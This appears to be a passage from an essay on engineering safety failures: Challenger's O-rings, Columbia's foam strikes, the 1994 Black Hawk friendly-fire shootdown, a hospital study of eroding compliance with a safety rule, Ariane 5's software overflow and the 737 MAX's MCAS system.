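Thiokol and NASA already had data that could have helped Boisjoly. On the call, they compared only the flights on which rings had shown damage or signs of heat, and the launch temperatures of those flights were scattered between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission also counted the flights without either, and found that rings had shown damage or signs of heat on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

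The change in the leak test complicates this comparison, since all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure in the joints between segments. But the Commission's table shows the same pattern among the 15 flights after the change. All four cold flights had damage or signs of heat in those joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six affected would be about 1 in 90. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line between cold and warm after seeing the results. Even so, the pattern was a good reason not to launch in much colder weather.

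### Feynman's objection to the safety factor

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Commission and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. The appendix attacks NASA for treating damage as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded a ring about a third of the way to the centre of its cross-section, and tests suggested that the ring would fail only if the cut reached the centre. Officials described this as a safety factor of three.

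Feynman compares the ring to a bridge. Engineers might design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Engineers also can't predict how deep the next crack will be from the depth of this one unless they understand what causes the cracking.

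NASA's own figures show that the margin meant little. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, and that the worst loss in a joint between segments had been 0.053 inches, a safety factor of about 2.4. But earlier flight reviews had compared a predicted maximum loss of 0.090 inches with a tested limit of 0.095, a margin of under 6 per cent. The nozzle ring that lost 0.171 inches had exceeded both limits.

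Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one, but it lost two in its first 113 flights.

### Foam from Columbia's fuel tank

The shuttle's external fuel tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and a layer of foam insulation kept ice from forming on it. The original specification, quoted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), allowed no debris to come off the tank's critical zone except through normal wear from heating. The designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the shuttle, and they specified a heat shield that could withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from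 waist height.

Debris hit the shuttle on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which photographs exist. The biggest pieces often came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near the point where the external fuel tank joined the front of the shuttle. At first, NASA classified each known loss from the ramp as an in-flight anomaly, so it had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Over time, NASA became less strict about what counted as resolving it.

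| Year | What happened | What NASA decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | First known loss of foam from the bipod ramp | Closed the anomaly after repairing the shuttle's tiles, without correcting the cause |
| 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off near the ramp, and the shuttle had the largest area of tile damage so far | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
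| 1993 | Foam came off other parts of the tank on two flights | Called the debris "in-family", or within past experience |
| 1997 | Debris hit the shuttle 308 times | Adjusted the foam over nine flights, then closed the anomaly when losses fell to an "acceptable level" |
| October 2002 | Foam from the ramp damaged a booster's insulation | Did not declare an anomaly, and eventually put off the study of the cause until after the next two flights |

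The two decisions in 1992 contradicted each other. NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat it had decided to tolerate, while something that was "not a safety-of-flight issue" posed no threat to the shuttle or its crew. By 2002, managers were using the two terms almost interchangeably. They also increasingly thought of foam as a "turnaround" problem, one that delayed the next launch because workers had to repair the tiles.

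After the October 2002 loss, the manager of the tank project argued at the review for the next flight that it was safe to fly. In his slides, he said that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the ramp's design had not changed, although it had. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would keep its foam. The Board later counted seven losses among the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, a rate of about 10 per cent.

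Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, foam from the left bipod ramp broke off and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Managers learned of the strike on the second day of the flight, but they declined to ask for photographs of the shuttle in orbit and discounted the possibility that hot gas could burn through. The shuttle broke up during re-entry.

### What a lucky escape is worth

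The 112 flights without losing a shuttle to foam are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, all 112 would still escape that fate about 32 per cent of the time. The bipod ramp had lost foam on six known flights before Columbia's last. If one such loss in five were fatal, six harmless ones in a row would happen about a quarter of the time. Past strikes had also mostly damaged tiles, so they were poor evidence about the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material.

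Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this kind of reasoning experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew of earlier lucky escapes were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same information about the odds of failure.

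This is close to what NASA did with eroded seals and lost foam. However, the participants made hypothetical choices, without months of test data or colleagues to argue with. The experiments therefore show that people can easily make this mistake, but not how much it influenced any particular launch.

### Why the lesson of Challenger did not hold

During the Challenger inquiry, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, cited foam damage to an earlier flight in his testimony to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

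NASA redesigned the booster joint after the accident, but the Commission had also criticised its general practice of concentrating on problems outside its past experience. Under that practice, a serious fault could drop out of the tracking system because it happened often. The later category of "in-family" problems had the same weakness. Its definition allowed managers to include performance outside the specified limits if it had happened before and the programme approved.

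Some practices improved for a while. In 1988, two years after Challenger, debris badly damaged the heat shield of the shuttle Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect it with a camera on a robotic arm, and engineers examined the pictures while the shuttle was still in orbit. Atlantis had lost a tile, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to lie underneath may have saved the shuttle. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, but managers turned down other ways of getting pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw this contrast as a failure of institutional memory.

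The Board also found that NASA required engineers to revisit a hazard analysis when someone changed a design or replaced a part, but not when a part behaved in a way the analysis had ruled out. Budget cuts and reorganisation during the 1990s had made responsibilities less clear, and the safety staff who were supposed to challenge decisions had stayed silent about foam. Fixing the booster joint could not solve any of these problems.

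### Did managers knowingly trade safety for the schedule?

Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA reached disaster mostly by following its rules. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and presented it for review, and managers approved the next flight. The approved damage then became the baseline for judging the next case. The Columbia Board also applied her term, the normalisation of deviance, to the shuttle's history of foam loss.

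The rival account is that managers knew the shuttle was dangerous and flew it anyway to meet the schedule. The Rogers Commission partly agreed. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission found that the joints were hazardous and that Marshall's and Thiokol's managers either knew this or ought to have known it. But a manager who should have known may have sincerely believed that the joints were safe.

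Much of the evidence supports Vaughan. Mulloy asked for a full history of the erosion after the cold flight in January 1985, and he imposed the launch constraint himself. Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, because tests suggested that the second ring would seal during the first fraction of a second. People who were knowingly gambling with a crew's lives would have had little reason to document the problem so extensively.

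But NASA did not always follow its rules. Marshall left the first erosion out of its tracking system. It was also required to report the launch constraint to the next level of management, but did not. Officials approved the 1983 waiver outside the board that normally handled such changes, although members of that board signed it. Thiokol asked to close a problem that it had not solved. Vaughan's account explains these lapses less well than it explains why people thought the damage was acceptable.

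NASA was also under schedule pressure before Columbia's last flight. It was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Some senior managers told the Board there was no undue pressure, but the workforce described a good deal of it, and the Board concluded that the workforce was right. If NASA had delayed the next flight after the October 2002 foam loss beyond early December, a station crew would have stayed in orbit past its 180-day limit and NASA would have missed the February 2004 date.

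The two explanations are compatible if pressure affected how much evidence managers demanded. A manager who wants to launch may accept a weak argument that the foam is harmless and sincerely believe it. Feynman describes something similar in the Challenger case, where engineers could not meet the original safety criteria on schedule, so people altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". This explanation seems to fit both accidents better than the idea that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule, although documents and testimony cannot settle what each manager privately believed.

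## A friendly-fire shootdown and a hospital rule: practice departs from procedure

NASA's managers knew that the shuttle was violating its design requirements and discussed the problem before each decision to keep flying. Practice can also drift from written procedure without anyone noticing how far. Two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people on board, although the commanders had many rules to prevent such an attack. Investigators later worked out how people had stopped following those rules. In a French hospital, researchers measured declining compliance with a much smaller safety rule as it happened.

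### The rules over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies set up Operation Provide Comfort to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. They banned Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel, and US Air Force fighters based at Incirlik in Turkey patrolled this no-fly zone. US Army Black Hawk helicopters from another Turkish base carried people and supplies, usually to a headquarters at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. Controllers directed the air traffic from an AWACS radar plane.

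Friendly fire was a well-known hazard, and the commanders had set up safeguards at every level. Leveson compares the written requirements with what people were doing by April 1994.

| Requirement | Usual practice | Local reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | Helicopters often went in first | They flew to Zakhu almost daily, and commanders had made an exception for them |
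| The controller for flights outside the zone hands aircraft over to the controller for the zone | The first controller kept the helicopters | Most spent only a few minutes in the zone, so two handovers seemed wasteful |
| Aircraft in the zone use its radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for flights outside it | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, and staff had presented this to the commander as a safety measure |
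| Aircraft in the zone transmit its identification code | Helicopters kept the code for flights outside it | The Army's copy of the daily orders did not mention a second code |
| The daily orders tell pilots which friendly aircraft to expect | The orders gave helicopter times "as required" | Helicopter crews often learned their destinations only at Zakhu |
| AWACS controllers track every aircraft in the zone | They paid little attention to helicopters | Helicopters usually made short trips, and mountains often hid them from radar |

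The code mismatch had lasted about two years. Someone at the air headquarters had decided that aircraft should switch codes on entering the zone. The printed orders at Incirlik included the change, but the electronic version that the Army received did not. Controllers on the AWACS had known for months that the helicopters were using the wrong code, but nobody corrected the pilots.

The F-16 fighter squadrons collected information about helicopter flights for themselves because their pilots often flew low and might hit a helicopter, but an F-15 squadron across the street did not because its pilots normally stayed high.

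Some of the reasons in the table come from people who were facing prosecution. At one trial, witnesses said the controllers had not mentioned the wrong code because crews tried to minimize radio traffic, the helicopter pilots should have known the code, and pilots disliked being told what to do. Leveson suspects that they thought of these reasons afterwards, since the controllers had had months to raise the matter on the ground.

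### The shootdown

On 14 April, the Black Hawks landed at Zakhu and then left for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone, with senior officers on board. The pilots told a controller on the AWACS that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", the code names for Zakhu and Irbil. He did not know where Lima was and did not look it up. Mountains hid the helicopters from the radar, and the AWACS crew eventually removed their symbol from the screen.

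Two F-15 pilots entered the zone believing theirs were the first allied aircraft there that day. The flight list showed them first, and nobody had mentioned helicopters at the morning briefing or in two radio checks. When the lead pilot reported a slow, low-flying contact, a controller replied that he had nothing on his radar there. After a second report, the pilot was told there was a radar return, but not that it might be friendly.

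The lead pilot then flew past the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side. He took them for Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks' extra fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds, and only 5 per cent of the slides in the pilots' most recent recognition training had shown helicopters. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile, about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

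The fighters' electronic identification equipment had not helped either. It showed the helicopters as friendly for about a second and then stopped. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the helicopters' use of the wrong code, but GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative office of the US Congress, rejects this explanation. A later Air Force analysis indicated that the pilots should have received a reply with the settings they described, whatever code the helicopters were using. The wrong code, one of the departures in the table, may therefore have contributed nothing to the deaths.

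The fighter pilots also broke a rule that is harder to explain as a sensible local adjustment. It required them to report any unidentified aircraft they intercepted to an officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. They did not report to him, and although he overheard their calls to the controllers, he did not expect them to fire so soon. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer when he ordered them to break off an attack. The director of air operations then met with the F-15 representative and told him that the officer's word was final. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the F-15 squadron, had attended that meeting, but officials said the fighter pilots all knew about the warning.

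Officials also described an unusually intense rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots, and one thought it might explain why the pilots rushed to shoot. The officials saw no need to hurry, because the helicopters threatened nobody. The pilots may have misunderstood the rule or felt free to ignore it, and their later testimony, given under threat of prosecution, does not show which.

### Practical drift

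Scott Snook, a US Army colonel, developed the idea of practical drift from this case in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He defined it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*). In his theory, an organisation moves through four stages, which he calls designed, engineered, applied and failed.

Planners design an operation for the moments when all its parts have to work together, so they write strict rules for everyone, such as a single radio frequency for the whole zone. In the engineered stage, the operation is running and people still follow the rules, but on most days the groups hardly depend on one another. A helicopter crew can fly to Zakhu and back without meeting a fighter, so the rules burden the crew on every trip and rarely benefit it.

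In the applied stage, each group therefore adjusts the rules to suit its own work. Controllers stop handing over helicopters, and Army crews stop expecting fighters to search the zone first. These adjustments save effort and cause no trouble, so newcomers learn them as the normal way to work.

The operation fails when events suddenly make the groups depend on one another again. Each group knows about its own shortcuts but expects the others to follow the original rules. The F-15 pilots assumed that no helicopter would enter before them and that the AWACS would tell them if one did. The helicopter crews thought the AWACS was following their flight. Each group's assumptions would have been safe if the others had followed the written procedures.

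Practical drift can happen without anyone seeing a warning sign, whereas the normalisation of deviance at NASA involved engineers who saw damage and gradually came to accept it. "Drift" is perhaps a misleading word, since each group was steering towards something it wanted. Snook titled one section of his conclusion "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?"

Snook's theory also gives a reason to worry that rules added after an accident will erode in turn. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily orders. Helicopter crews later had to keep to published routes and times, and to contact the AWACS at least every 20 minutes while flying. These rules fill obvious gaps. But the Army had kept its flight plans loose because its missions changed from day to day, and the new rules did not make the missions more predictable. Crews would probably feel the same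 pressure to relax the rules once the accident was no longer recent.

### Where Leveson disagrees with Snook

Leveson agrees that people adapted their work, but she thinks Snook pays too little attention to the commanders above them. One of his explanations is that a broken radar console on the AWACS forced the controller for flights outside the zone to sit away from the controller for flights inside it, so the two talked less. Leveson replies that controllers normally didn't hand helicopters over to each other even when they sat side by side. The controller who had moved also thought the helicopters were still near the border that day, so he could not have told his colleague where they really were.

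Snook also points out that this AWACS crew had never trained together. Leveson finds this unconvincing as an explanation because experienced controllers, and even the instructors, disagreed about who was responsible for helicopters. Two instructors were on board to explain local practice to the new crew, but one was taking a break and the other was asleep. One of them later testified that he had never thought it necessary to teach crews how to work out a helicopter's destination, so even if the instructors had been more conscientious, they might simply have passed on the shortcuts.

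The helicopter crews stayed on the wrong frequency because they had been instructed to, so not every departure from procedure was a shortcut. The people who wrote the fighter pilots' procedures did not know about this instruction, and their list of aircraft without anti-jamming radios left out the Black Hawks. This is another case of asynchronous evolution, and stricter discipline among the helicopter crews would not have prevented it. The evidence for the instruction comes from one book by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims, who attended the hearings. Leveson notes that neither the accident board's report nor Snook mentions the instruction.

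In Leveson's account, commanders no longer had a way to notice such mismatches. The mission changed in 1991, but investigators in 1994 found no evidence that anyone had updated the operations plan. The helicopter unit had sent no one to the weekly air scheduling meetings since December 1993, and the last staff officer who actively coordinated helicopter flights with the air headquarters left in January 1994. In October 1993, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They did not get new radios until after the shootdown.

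The commander drew the wrong conclusions from his own experience. He often rode in the helicopters, heard the pilots report their position to the AWACS, and assumed the controllers were tracking them. The briefings he attended as an F-16 pilot covered the helicopter flights, so he assumed the F-15 pilots were given the same information.

Leveson's account implies that someone with authority over all the groups has to check regularly whether their practices still fit together, which is a different remedy from joint training. Her evidence for the missing coordination is strong because it comes largely from dated plans and meeting attendance rather than people's later accounts of their thinking. She is less able to explain why the F-15 pilots fired so quickly, and she doesn't claim to know.

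### A hospital rule measured for a year

*The natural lifespan of a safety policy* (Maurice, Auroy and Vincent, 2010) followed a rule from its first day at Percy, a French military teaching hospital. The chief anaesthetist wanted doctors to plan each anaesthetic more fully. The day before surgery, they had to record which drugs they would use to put the patient to sleep, how they would keep the patient asleep, and how they would keep the airway open. The doctor who visited the patient was often not the one in the operating theatre, so a written plan might prevent mistakes.

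All the staff signed the new protocol. Two investigators, both anaesthetists on the ward, checked patients' files without telling their colleagues. The checks ran for three weeks before the rule began, two weeks just after, and three weeks each at six and twelve months. They covered 717 patients who had general anaesthesia. During the year, nobody sent reminders or told the staff how well they were doing.

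Before the rule, doctors recorded an average of 62 per cent of the items. They noted the drugs for 70 to 80 per cent of patients, but the other two items for only 40 to 45 per cent. Just after the rule began, the average rose to 78 per cent, and the best-recorded item, the muscle relaxant, reached 86 per cent. At six months, compliance was slightly lower, but the drop was not statistically significant. Between six and twelve months, compliance fell almost to its level before the rule.

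Maurice and colleagues found that doctors complied more often for the first operation of the day, which was usually the most complex, and less often for unscheduled surgery. By twelve months, doctors were also complying less often for patients scheduled for Monday surgery. Those patients needed a visit on Sunday, when a single anaesthetist had to see everyone on Monday's list and handle emergencies.

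Compliance varied widely between doctors. One complied well throughout, while another never did and said afterwards that he had not seen the point of the rule. Two others improved at first and then slipped. The researchers thought a major trigger of the decline was a senior anaesthetist who had followed the rule at first and then stopped. He had refused to come back on a Sunday to see a patient who had arrived late and was not in danger. After discussing this episode, the staff concluded that the rule caused problems and was not strictly necessary.

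The measurements make the decline hard to dispute, but the evidence for what triggered it is weaker. The researchers interviewed four senior anaesthetists after showing them the results, so the doctors were explaining a decline they already knew about. The study also had no comparison ward where every senior doctor kept following the rule. Compliance might have fallen anyway, especially since the chief anaesthetist never raised the subject again.

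### Violations that people tolerate

The study also tested a model that several of the same researchers had helped develop. In *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006), the French doctor and safety researcher René Amalberti and colleagues built on Rasmussen's idea that work moves towards a boundary, and divided that movement into three phases.

At first, rules, equipment and training define a safe space in which people are supposed to work, which usually limits how much they can get done. In the second phase, the pressures that Rasmussen described push the work outside the official rules. Everyone knows about the violations, and managers often depend on them. Amalberti and colleagues call this area "borderline tolerated conditions of use". Driving slightly above the speed limit on an empty motorway is a similar case.

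In the third phase, the tolerated violations have become so ordinary that people stop noticing them, and some individuals go much further than their colleagues would accept. Violations are most likely to cause serious harm in this phase. Colleagues may find it hard to object because they also break the rules in smaller ways.

Amalberti and colleagues do not want managers to eliminate every violation in the second phase. Violations can make a system more flexible, for example when a doctor skips paperwork to treat a patient sooner. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, also notes that people sometimes break procedures with good intentions. A workplace can also have many violations because it has many safety rules. Maurice and colleagues cite aviation research in which intentional non-compliance made up 45 per cent of aircrews'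 errors and violations, but only 6 per cent of those cases affected the flight.

The practical advice is to discuss violations openly and agree as a group which ones are acceptable. That seems sensible for the anaesthesia rule, which many staff considered pointless in an emergency. It would have helped less in the Iraq shootdown, where each group could have agreed that its own shortcuts were harmless. Helicopter crews, fighter pilots and controllers would have needed to discuss those shortcuts together.

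Maurice and colleagues also suggest that hospitals might do better to leave out rules of small benefit. They think staff who ignore rules that are merely "nice to follow" may become careless about essential ones too. Their study did not measure compliance with any other rule, so it can't show this. Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018), in *‘Broken hospital windows’*, discuss a related theory from criminology, that visible disorder encourages people to commit further small offences. They present its use in hospitals as a matter for debate and say it may need separate studies.

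### Does drift appear only in hindsight?

The main objection to theories of drift is that investigators look for drift because an accident has happened. They work backwards from the accident and nearly always find people who departed from procedure. Nobody orders an inquiry into a squadron that has never harmed anyone, but one would probably find departures as well, since Rasmussen himself observed that people routinely modify their instructions.

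Suppose that 20 of 1,000 similar organisations have a major accident, and investigators find drift in 19 of those 20. The accident reports would be the same however common drift was among the other 980 organisations, so they can't show whether drift is linked to a higher risk of accidents. If 95 per cent of the other organisations have drifted too, the risk is 2 per cent with or without drift. If only 30 per cent have, the risk is about 6 per cent with drift, around 40 times the 0.15 per cent risk without it.

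Knowing the outcome also changes how investigators describe what people did. A pilot who skips a check may look efficient before a crash and negligent after it. It can also make earlier changes in practice seem to lead towards the accident. Helicopter crews and controllers presumably changed other habits in ways that made flying safer, but investigators have little reason to list those changes in an accident report.

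The Black Hawk case is open to this objection. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey tested Leveson's accident model by applying it to the shootdown, but a model that explains one known disaster well may be little help in predicting which operations will have the next one. Many of the shortcuts had existed for months or years without a shootdown. Leveson sometimes suggests that the shortcuts became dangerous because the helicopters went further into the zone than usual, but she also reports that helicopters had flown that far many times before.

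An investigator can trace how a particular departure from procedure contributed to an accident without knowing how common such departures are elsewhere. If the F-15 pilots' flight list had included two Black Hawks on their way to Irbil, the lead pilot would have had a strong reason to look again. This is a good argument that the departure contributed to the shootdown, but it doesn't show that organisations with more departures have more accidents.

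Another reply relies on warnings from before the outcome. The helicopter pilots complained about radar locks six months before the shootdown, so hindsight can't have produced their complaint. Hindsight may still have influenced which complaints investigators remembered, since complaints that aren't followed by an accident are easy to forget.

The hospital study answers part of the objection more directly. No accident prompted it, and the researchers chose the rule, the measurements and the ward before they knew that compliance would fall. This is good evidence that people can come to follow a safety rule less in ordinary work, and that the decline isn't always a product of investigators' hindsight.

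The study can't show that the same process leads to disasters. It covered one ward with nine anaesthetists, and the rule concerned paperwork. Staff might have kept to a rule with a more obvious purpose, such as checking a patient's blood type. None of the recorded adverse events were related to the rule, so the researchers could not test whether ignoring it made patients less safe. Compliance also fell back towards its old level but not below it. The ward lost most of an improvement, which is erosion of one requirement, but there is no sign that it became more dangerous than before the rule.

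*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey of how staff at two highly regarded children's hospitals gave medicines. Staff at the two hospitals reported similar levels of violations, with more in emergencies than in routine work. This supports the critics' point that violations found after an accident aren't necessarily unusual. But a survey at one moment can't show whether practice was getting worse, and people may not report their own violations accurately.

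A better test would follow many workplaces for years, record their practices before anything went wrong, and compare the outcomes of those that drifted from procedure with the outcomes of those that did not. Major accidents are so rare that researchers would probably have to count near misses instead. Maurice and colleagues proposed larger studies across several hospitals, including some on the rules that matter most. They warned that these would need long-term access to records and staff who trusted the researchers enough to admit near misses.

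## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX: changes made without a new safety analysis

Over northern Iraq, people changed the way they worked while the written rules stayed the same. Engineers can create a similar mismatch by changing a machine and keeping its old safety analysis. The new machine may then pass every check and still be dangerous. This happened with the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself on its first flight, and with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model whose two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Engineers made both changes deliberately and on known dates, so neither is an example of slow drift.

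### Ariane 5: software from an older rocket

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, to measure which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. Their design and software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where they had worked well.

Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed controllers who stopped a countdown in its last seconds to restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

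On 4 June 1996, this unnecessary function destroyed the rocket. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the failure to a number related to horizontal speed, which the software converted into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed below this limit for as long as the function ran. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

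The computer in the active unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup, which was running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke up. An identical backup protects against a random fault in one unit, but not against a design error in both.

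The engineers had looked for such errors and found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion. They protected only four, to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. Lions and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit could pass its own tests without anyone simulating an Ariane 5 flight. Later simulations of the whole rocket used a software model in place of the real unit, partly because the engineers considered the real one fully qualified. According to Lions and colleagues, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. They recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and running only the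 software needed during flight.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first Boeing 737 in 1967. Under US rules, a manufacturer can add an updated model to an existing approval and reuse some of the old tests and analyses if the changes are not significant enough to need a new approval. Boeing applied to add the 737 MAX to the existing 737 approval in 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017.

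The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions, they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing responded with some aerodynamic changes and a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

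The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT, 2019), gives two reasons for MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the pilot's controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

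### A stronger function with the same hazard rating

Flight tests showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing revised the system in March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft.

| | Original design | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which MCAS could act | Higher speeds | Low speeds as well |
| Largest movement in one activation | 0.6° | 2.5° at low speed, falling to 0.65° at high speed |
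| Uncorrected activations needed to use up the stabiliser's 4.2° of nose-down travel | 7 | 2 |
| Rating of an unintended activation in normal flight | Major | Major |

Aviation engineers rate a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. According to KNKT, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one only once in 10 million. For a hazardous failure, the manufacturer must also trace how the failure of each part could lead to the hazard. Because Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as major, it did not have to do this analysis or give MCAS a second sensor.

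Boeing reviewed the rating after strengthening MCAS and judged that it could stay the same overall, because it considered an unintended activation most serious at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how well Boeing tested this. One passage describes a simulator trial of the full movement at low speed, and Boeing rated the effect as only minor. According to another passage, Boeing simulated no more than 0.6°. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, mentions a simulator evaluation after the change but gives no angle.

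Boeing therefore did reconsider the hazard, but it kept the assumption that pilots would correct each activation before the next one. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations during development and decided that, for this reason, they were no worse than a single one. If pilots did not fully undo each movement, the stronger MCAS could push the stabiliser to its limit in two activations.

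KNKT argues that the sensor was not reliable enough for a hazardous rating. It estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the first crash. With two sensors on each aircraft, one failure in that period means one per million sensor hours. That rate would be acceptable for a major failure but is ten times too high for a hazardous one, though an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain. Boeing's records for all 737s show 25 false or genuine stall warnings around take-off, mostly from sensor failures, over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is roughly one in 10 million hours, about the limit for a hazardous failure. A stronger reason for the higher rating is that it would have required Boeing to examine what a single bad sensor could do.

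### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The major rating depended on pilots reacting correctly and quickly. In the simulator, Boeing's test pilots could control the aircraft by pulling back on the control column. They could then "trim" it, using switches on the column to move the stabiliser back until they no longer had to pull. Pilots could also turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two other switches, but Boeing did not consider this necessary.

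NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force on the column, for example by trimming.
- They would follow any emergency procedure they had learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they agreed with FAA guidance. Boeing also followed FAA guidance in assuming that the crew would respond within three seconds. The stabiliser would move 0.81° in that time. At the same rate, a full movement of 2.5° would take just over nine seconds.

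The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the fault that might cause MCAS to move it. On a real MAX, a false angle-of-attack reading would also make the captain's control column vibrate loudly to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the test pilots had to identify the problem with these warnings going off. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' reactions.

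Two features of MCAS made its behaviour harder to recognise. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped an electric nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled this safeguard while MCAS was operating. MCAS also reset whenever a pilot used the trim switches, and it acted again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. Boeing expected pilots to respond by trimming, but if they trimmed too briefly each time, the stabiliser would gradually move further nose-down.

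### Who knew about the change

Boeing updated its hazard assessment after the 2016 revision, but the stabiliser safety assessment, which depended on it, still described an MCAS limited to 0.6°. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff that MCAS would act at lower speeds and with more authority, and gave the FAA a revised system description. According to KNKT, the FAA's flight-control specialists may still not have known about these changes, because the safety assessment did not include the new analysis.

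Also in March 2016, Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and from the list of differences that pilots had to learn. It argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that pilots weren't expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures would deal with any fault. The FAA group responsible for training accepted this, although nobody recorded the reasoning in meeting minutes. The discussions did not cover repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor.

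So the function became stronger, but an important safety document and the pilots' training did not change to match, which was another case of asynchronous evolution. The FAA had received information about the new limit, but that did not ensure that the people judging the stabiliser's safety had it.

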